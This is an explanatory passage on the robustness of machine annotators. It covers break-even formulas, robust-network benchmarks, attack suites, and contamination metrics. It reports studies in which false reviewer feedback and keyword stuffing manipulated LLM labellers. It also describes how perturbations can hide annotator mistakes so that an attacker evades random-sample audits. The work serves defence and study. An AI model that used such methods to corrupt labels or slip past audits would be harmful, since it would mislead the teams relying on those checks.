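Human labels on a random sample are the best-tested protection for conclusions drawn from machine labels. Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using them. With 100 human labels alone, researchers reported a non-existent effect about 10% of the time. Combining human and machine labels without a statistical correction raised this to between 30% and 40%, because the machine's errors aren't random. Corrections brought false findings down to the intended rate, but some raised the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. Even with 1,000 human labels alone, the risk of some kind of wrong conclusion was 20%. The study tested labelling itself, but with ordinary errors and no attacker.

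Reviewers can find more errors by concentrating on the labels that are most often wrong. In the experiments by Alaofi and colleagues, GPT-4 with a basic prompt labelled 53% of passages relevant, and only 56% of those labels were right. Of its "not relevant" labels, 92% were right. At those rates, 1,000 passages would include about 233 errors among the 530 labelled relevant and 38 among the other 470. Checking only the first group would find 86% of the errors while reviewing about half the passages. It would also cover passages stuffed with keywords to make them look relevant. Reviewers would still need a random sample of the whole pool to estimate overall accuracy.

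An annotator can agree with human labels on ordinary items and still be easy to manipulate. Alaofi and colleagues found that annotators given the basic prompt agreed well with human judges but were much easier to fool than that agreement suggested. They recommend separate tests with items whose correct label is certain, such as random words with a query inserted. A team can mix such items into its pool and count how many the annotator mislabels.

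When a person reviews a machine's label, the person's answer should replace it. Some content moderation systems instead show the reviewer's comment to the model and let it decide again, which gives an attacker who can pose as a reviewer another way to change the label. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models false feedback on hate-speech labels. On one dataset, simply contradicting the model lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 83.9% to 80.5% and Gemini 2.5's from 84.8% to 64.7%. The most effective feedback lowered them to 63.4% and 43.7%. Telling the models to be wary of misleading feedback reduced the damage but didn't prevent it.

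## What resistance to attack costs in annotation accuracy

A robust annotator labels more perturbed items correctly than a standard annotator, but usually fewer clean ones. Which annotator is more accurate overall therefore depends on r, the share of the pool that the attacker has perturbed.

### The break-even point

Annotation accuracy is (1 − r) × C + r × P, where C is accuracy on clean items and P is accuracy on perturbed ones. Setting the two annotators' accuracies equal and solving for r gives the break-even point:

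r* = (C_std − C_rob) / ( (C_std − C_rob) + (P_rob − P_std) )

Suppose the standard annotator labels 94% of clean photographs and 0% of perturbed ones correctly, while the robust annotator labels 82% and 50% correctly, respectively. The robust annotator loses 12 points on clean photographs and gains 50 on perturbed ones, so r* is 12/62, or about 0.19. This is close to the point where Zhu and colleagues' curves crossed.

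| Share perturbed (r) | Standard annotator | Robust annotator | Correct labels gained by using the robust annotator on 10,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.0% | 82.0% | −1,200 |
| 0.1 | 84.6% | 78.8% | −580 |
| 0.5 | 47.0% | 66.0% | +1,900 |
| 1 | 0.0% | 50.0% | +5,000 |

A team rarely knows r, but accuracy is linear in r, so average accuracy depends only on the expected value of r. If there is a 90% chance of no attack and a 10% chance that an attacker has perturbed everything, the expected r is 0.1 and the standard annotator is more accurate on average. However, using the standard annotator also means a 10% chance that every label in the pool is wrong, and a team may prefer to give up six points of accuracy to avoid that risk.

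Making a network robust lowers its accuracy on unperturbed data more when the task is harder. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, trained an 18-layer network on three datasets, with and without adversarial training. At 8/255, PGD reduced the standard network's accuracy to zero on all three. The last column is calculated from their figures.

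| Dataset | Classes | Standard, clean | Robust, clean | Robust, perturbed | Break-even r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.4% | 84.1% | 52.0% | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 76.6% | 59.2% | 28.2% | 0.38 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 64.0% | 47.2% | 22.0% | 0.43 |

### When some errors cost more than others

The break-even point treats every wrong label as equally harmful. An attacker chooses which items to get mislabelled, so those errors may do more damage than ordinary ones. If an error on a perturbed item costs w times as much as an error on a clean one, the gain on perturbed items counts w times:

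r* = 12 / (12 + w × 50)

At w = 10, the robust annotator is the better choice once the attacker has perturbed 2.3% of the pool, or 234 of the team's photographs. At w = 100, the threshold falls to 24 photographs.

An attack on a single class shows why w can be high. If the attacker perturbs 600 of the pool's 1,000 cats to get them labelled "dog", the standard annotator still has the higher overall accuracy, 88.4% against 80.1%. But it labels only 376 of the cats correctly, while the robust annotator labels 628 correctly, assuming the robust annotator's accuracy is the same for every class. A team that cares about each class should therefore compare the annotators class by class.

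### Why robust annotators do worse on clean items

On some data, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. In one numerical version, each item has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. It also has 3,071 weak features, each of which leans towards the correct label by 0.05 on average, with noise of typical size 1. Averaging the weak features gives the right label 99.7% of the time, so together they predict the label better than the strong feature does.

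An attacker who can change every feature by 0.1 can make all the weak features lean toward the wrong class, but can't reverse the strong one. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore 95% accurate with or without an attack. To do better on clean data, a classifier has to follow the weak features when they disagree with the strong one. But an attacked cat, with a strong feature for "cat" and weak ones for "dog", looks just like one of the 5% of clean dogs whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier therefore mislabels the same share of attacked cats as it labels correctly among those clean dogs. If its error rate on clean data is δ, its accuracy under attack can't exceed (0.95/0.05) × δ, or 19δ. A classifier that is 99.7% accurate on clean data is at most 5.7% accurate under attack.

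TRADES, the training loss that Carmon and colleagues used, has a weight β that adjusts the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack. With β at 6, Tao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 81.1% accurate on clean images and 53.3% accurate under PGD, compared with 84.1% and 52.0% for plain adversarial training. On a partly perturbed pool, TRADES at this setting labels more images correctly than plain adversarial training only if r is above 0.69, so the setting with the highest accuracy under attack is often the wrong one for an annotator.

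Accuracy on clean images also depends on the perturbation budget used in training. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained by a fast, single-step method was 89.0% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images when the budget was 2/255, 85.7% at 4/255 and 79.8% at 8/255. A team that can rule out large perturbations can therefore train with a smaller budget and lose less accuracy.

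Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness* that photographs don't force a conflict like the constructed one. In standard image datasets, pictures of different classes are more than twice the usual perturbation budget apart, so the balls of allowed perturbations around them don't overlap. A classifier could therefore, in principle, label every picture correctly and keep that label throughout its ball. They blame training methods for failing to find such a classifier.

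Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, point to limited data as a cause of the tradeoff. Even if a perfect robust model exists, training on correctly labelled perturbed examples can raise the error on clean data, because fitting those examples changes the model's predictions elsewhere and there is too little other data to constrain them. They show that additional unlabelled data can remove this problem. This is consistent with Carmon and colleagues' experiment, in which adding 500,000 unlabelled images raised accuracy on both clean and perturbed images.

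The evidence on photographs suggests that much of the loss in accuracy is avoidable. But an argument that an accurate, attack-resistant classifier exists doesn't show how to find it, and gaps between the pictures in a dataset don't guarantee that a person would still recognise every picture in between.

### How accurate robust networks are now

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, tests its entries with AutoAttack. Its most robust CIFAR-10 network in April 2026 came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The table gives the leaderboard's accuracies at 8/255 and two break-even points. The first is against the leaderboard's own standard network, which scores 94.78% on clean images and 0% on perturbed ones. The second is against the vision transformer that Carlini and colleagues used,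 which was 97.9% accurate on clean images, and assumes that an attack would reduce that accuracy to zero.

| Robust network | Clean | Perturbed | Break-even, 94.78% annotator | Break-even, 97.9% annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 59.53% | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 0.01 | 0.05 |

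A break-even point near 0.19 therefore applies to the robust networks of the late 2010s. With the best current robust network, the team would get about 110 fewer correct labels on a clean pool than with the leaderboard's standard network, but would get more once an attacker had perturbed about 150 photographs.

The team couldn't train such a network itself. Bartoldson and colleagues used all of CIFAR-10's labelled training images, 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train theirs. The team could use a public robust network instead if the network's classes match its own. Harder tasks also remain far from solved. On CIFAR-100, the leading RobustBench entry correctly labels 75.22% of clean images and 42.66% of perturbed ones.

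To find out how far more computing could take robustness, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and fitted a formula to the results. For perfect synthetic images, it is

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E stays constant. The fitted formula implies that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading GPUs of the time.

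To find the reason for the ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4 label the 2,629 perturbed test images that the best network had got wrong. Assuming people would label all the other images correctly, the average person would be right on 90.46% of the whole set, almost exactly the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the attack had hidden the original object or made it look like something else. Without those images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

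Three reviewers from one research group are a small sample, and the close match with the ceiling may be partly luck. Still, the invalid images are a reason to doubt that a perturbed photograph always keeps its original label. They made up 7% of the test set, and a person asked to correct such a photograph might agree with the attacker. However, they came from attacks on a very robust network, and an attacker usually needs a much smaller change to fool a standard annotator.

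Progress on the leaderboard has been slow since. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* notes that the best accuracy under attack rose from 44% to 71% in six years. Bartoldson and colleagues added less than three points in 2024, and nobody had beaten their figure by April 2026. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* also found diminishing returns. Ten times as much data reduced the success rate of attacks by about 3.2% on average, and a tenfold larger model reduced it by about 13.4%. The attacks in that study didn't search for the worst perturbation, so these rates don't apply directly to PGD.

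### Mixing a standard and a robust annotator

A team can run both kinds of annotator and average their probabilities:

p = (1 − α) × p_std + α × p_rob

The mix works if the robust annotator is more confident when it resists an attack than when it mislabels a clean photograph. The table shows three hypothetical photographs of cats with α = 0.6.

| Photograph | Standard annotator | Robust annotator | Mix |
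|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | cat 0.99, dog 0.01 | cat 0.35, dog 0.45 | cat 0.61, dog 0.27 |
| Perturbed | cat 0.00, dog 1.00 | cat 0.85, dog 0.10 | cat 0.51, dog 0.46 |
| Perturbed | cat 0.00, dog 1.00 | cat 0.50, dog 0.30 | cat 0.30, dog 0.58 |

On the clean photograph, the robust annotator has low confidence in its wrong label, and mixing in the standard annotator corrects it. On the perturbed photographs, the standard annotator predicts the wrong label with full confidence, so the mixture predicts "cat" only if the robust annotator's lead for "cat" exceeds (1 − α)/α, which is 0.67 here. The lead on the third photograph is too small, so the mixture mislabels it even though the robust annotator alone labels it correctly.

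RobustBench lists two classifiers of this kind. MixedNUTS, which combines the outputs with a nonlinear formula and needs no extra training, scores 95.19% on clean images and 69.71% on perturbed ones. The other, which adds a small network to control the mix, scores 95.23% and 68.06%. A robust network with the same design as the one inside MixedNUTS, and the same amount of synthetic data, scores 93.25% and 70.69% on its own. Mixing therefore gains about two points on clean images and loses one under attack, which improves overall accuracy unless the attacker has perturbed more than two thirds of the pool. MixedNUTS would also label more of a pool correctly than Bartoldson and colleagues' network if r is below 0.27.

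Certificates and abstention also offer protection, but certificates cover much smaller perturbations and abstention leaves items for people to label.

### Asking people where the annotators disagree

Human labels are most useful on photographs that the two annotators label differently. Suppose again that a fifth of the pool is perturbed, and that the standard annotator is 94% accurate on clean photographs and 0% on perturbed ones, while the robust annotator is 82% and 50% accurate. Suppose also that the standard annotator gets every clean photograph right that the robust one does, and that both give the same label whenever both are wrong. They then disagree on 960 clean photographs, where the standard annotator is right, and 1,000 perturbed ones, where the robust one is right. If people label all 1,960, annotation accuracy reaches 85.2%. If people instead label 1,960 random photographs and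 the robust annotator labels the rest, accuracy is 80.4%.

If nobody has attacked the pool, the team would pay for 1,200 human labels and learn only that the standard annotator was right every time. It can avoid this by first having people label a random sample of 200 disagreements and counting how often each annotator is right. The team doesn't have to estimate r to choose between the annotators, because their accuracies can differ only on photographs where their labels differ. In the example, the sample estimates the difference in accuracy to within about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for 500 labels on random photographs.

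Comparing the two annotators' labels can't reveal the 1,000 perturbed photographs that both mislabel in the same way. An attacker who knows about both annotators would try to produce as many such photographs as possible.

### Testing with strong attacks

Every break-even point depends on P, and measuring P with a weak attack overestimates it. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a network kept 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD at 8/255 but 42.43% under AutoAttack. Its break-even point against the leaderboard's standard network is 0.23 using the PGD figure and 0.26 using the AutoAttack figure.

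AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as correctly labelled only if all four fail:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size while raising the ordinary training loss.
- APGD-DLR does the same with a loss based on the differences between class scores, so a defence can't weaken it by rescaling the scores.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
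- Square Attack changes random square patches and checks the output, so it works even when the gradients are misleading.

AutoAttack has no settings for the user to tune, so it is hard to run badly by accident. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack's designers re-tested more than 50 defended models and often found that the published accuracy under attack was over ten percentage points too high. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used weaker attacks for its comparison because AutoAttack pushed nearly all undefended models below 10% accuracy, leaving little to compare. It also cites criticism that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution.

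A fixed set of attacks can miss a weakness that an adaptive attack would find. MeanSparse modifies the internal features of Bartoldson and colleagues' network and appeared to raise its accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that accounted for the modification lowered the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's 73.71%. Another entry on RobustBench fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added perturbations computed on the network it had started from. RobustBench's maintainers invite such attacks and list the lowest known accuracy beside the AutoAttack result.

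An annotator's test report should give its accuracy on clean items (C) and on perturbed items (P) separately, along with the attack used and its perturbation budget. If the annotator labels each item independently, C and P are enough to calculate its overall accuracy for any perturbed fraction r. If it learns from the pool, perturbed items can change the labels it gives clean ones, so C depends on r. The team then has to measure both accuracies at several values of r, with the perturbed items spread across all classes in some tests and concentrated in one class in others.

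### C-Score and unwanted images in the pool

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *C-Score*, propose four measurements to take while a semi-supervised annotator trains on its pool:

- Pseudo-label entropy measures how widely the network spreads its probability over the classes.
- The class concentration index compares the average predicted probability of each class with an even split, and is zero if they match.
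- Semantic drift is the distance between a class's average scores on hand-labelled items and on pool items that the network confidently assigns to it.
- Gradient alignment measures whether the hand labels and the pseudo-labels push the network's last layer in the same direction.

They also write r for the contaminated share of the pool, but their contamination consists of ordinary images from outside the task, such as house numbers in a pool of animals and vehicles. Their experiments had no attacker.

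With 40 hand labels and a pool that was half house numbers, FixMatch's accuracy on clean test images fell only from 71.3% to 70.5%, well within the variation between runs, but the class concentration index rose from 0.14 to 0.55. The researchers conclude that the training process can be damaged even when accuracy is stable. Adding CIFAR-100 pictures, which are more like the task's own images, lowered the accuracy of FlexMatch, a related method, from 79.2% to 64.3%.

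A simpler explanation for the rise in the index is that the network has to spread its probability over the ten classes for every house number, even though no class fits. If it labelled the genuine images perfectly and put every house number in one class, that class would hold 55% of the predictions and the index would be 0.63. A value of 0.55 therefore shows that the pool is lopsided, but not that the network has become worse at labelling genuine images. Gradient alignment stayed near zero at every level of contamination, so it was of little use.

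The index would also be a poor way to detect the attack on 600 cats. Labelling them "dog" in an otherwise balanced and correctly labelled pool raises it from zero to about 0.04. That change would be easy to miss with FixMatch, whose index was already 0.14 on a clean pool, though a careful team might notice it with FlexMatch, whose index was 0.02. An attacker who spread the wrong labels evenly over the classes wouldn't change the index at all.

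### Perturbations that hide mistakes

An attacker can interfere with attempts to judge an annotator by checking a random sample of the pool by hand. Tao and colleagues studied perturbations that make a model give the right label to an image it would otherwise get wrong, which they call hypocritical examples. The attacker runs PGD with the sign reversed, so that each step lowers the loss for the correct label.

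With a budget of 8/255, this raised a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.4% to 100%. It also raised the accuracy of a network trained on random labels from 9.8%, no better than guessing, to 100%. People checking the labels would find no errors, because the labels are correct for those images.

Such help is harmless or even welcome for the pool. It becomes a problem when the team takes the result as a measure of the annotator and then uses that annotator on later data that nobody has improved. An attacker could also help the standard annotator on an early batch, so that the team picks it over a robust one, and then attack the next batch.

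Helpful and harmful perturbations can also cancel out in their effect on accuracy. The standard annotator mislabels 600 photographs in a clean pool of 10,000. An attacker with full knowledge of the annotator could perturb those 600 so that it labels them correctly, and perturb 600 cats so that it labels them "dog". Accuracy would stay at 94%, the same as the team measured on its clean validation set, even though the attacker had altered 12% of the pool. Without the helpful perturbations, accuracy would fall to about 88%, and a check of 500 photographs would probably reveal the attack. Tao and colleagues didn't test this combination, but PGD already produces both kinds of perturbation.

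Adversarial training helps only a little. On Tao and colleagues' adversarially trained network, helpful perturbations raised accuracy from 84.1% to 96.9%, hiding about 81% of its mistakes. With TRADES, they hid about 75%. Tao and colleagues also trained networks specifically to resist helpful perturbations. These networks balanced accuracy against hidden mistakes better than TRADES did, but perturbations could still hide many of their mistakes. Another design guaranteed that nearly half of its mistakes would stay visible under any attack within the budget, though it did worse in tests than the other two methods.

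A team can protect its check by keeping some photographs that no outsider could have altered, such as ones it took itself, and comparing the annotator's mistakes on them with its mistakes on the pool. A much higher accuracy on the pool is as suspicious as a much lower one. Even if the accuracies are equal, the team should compare which classes the annotator confuses. In the example, a check of 500 photographs would find about 30 mistakes, the same as on clean data, but every one would be a cat labelled "dog". An attacker could imitate the usual mix of mistakes, but would then have to give up most of the concentrated damage to one class.
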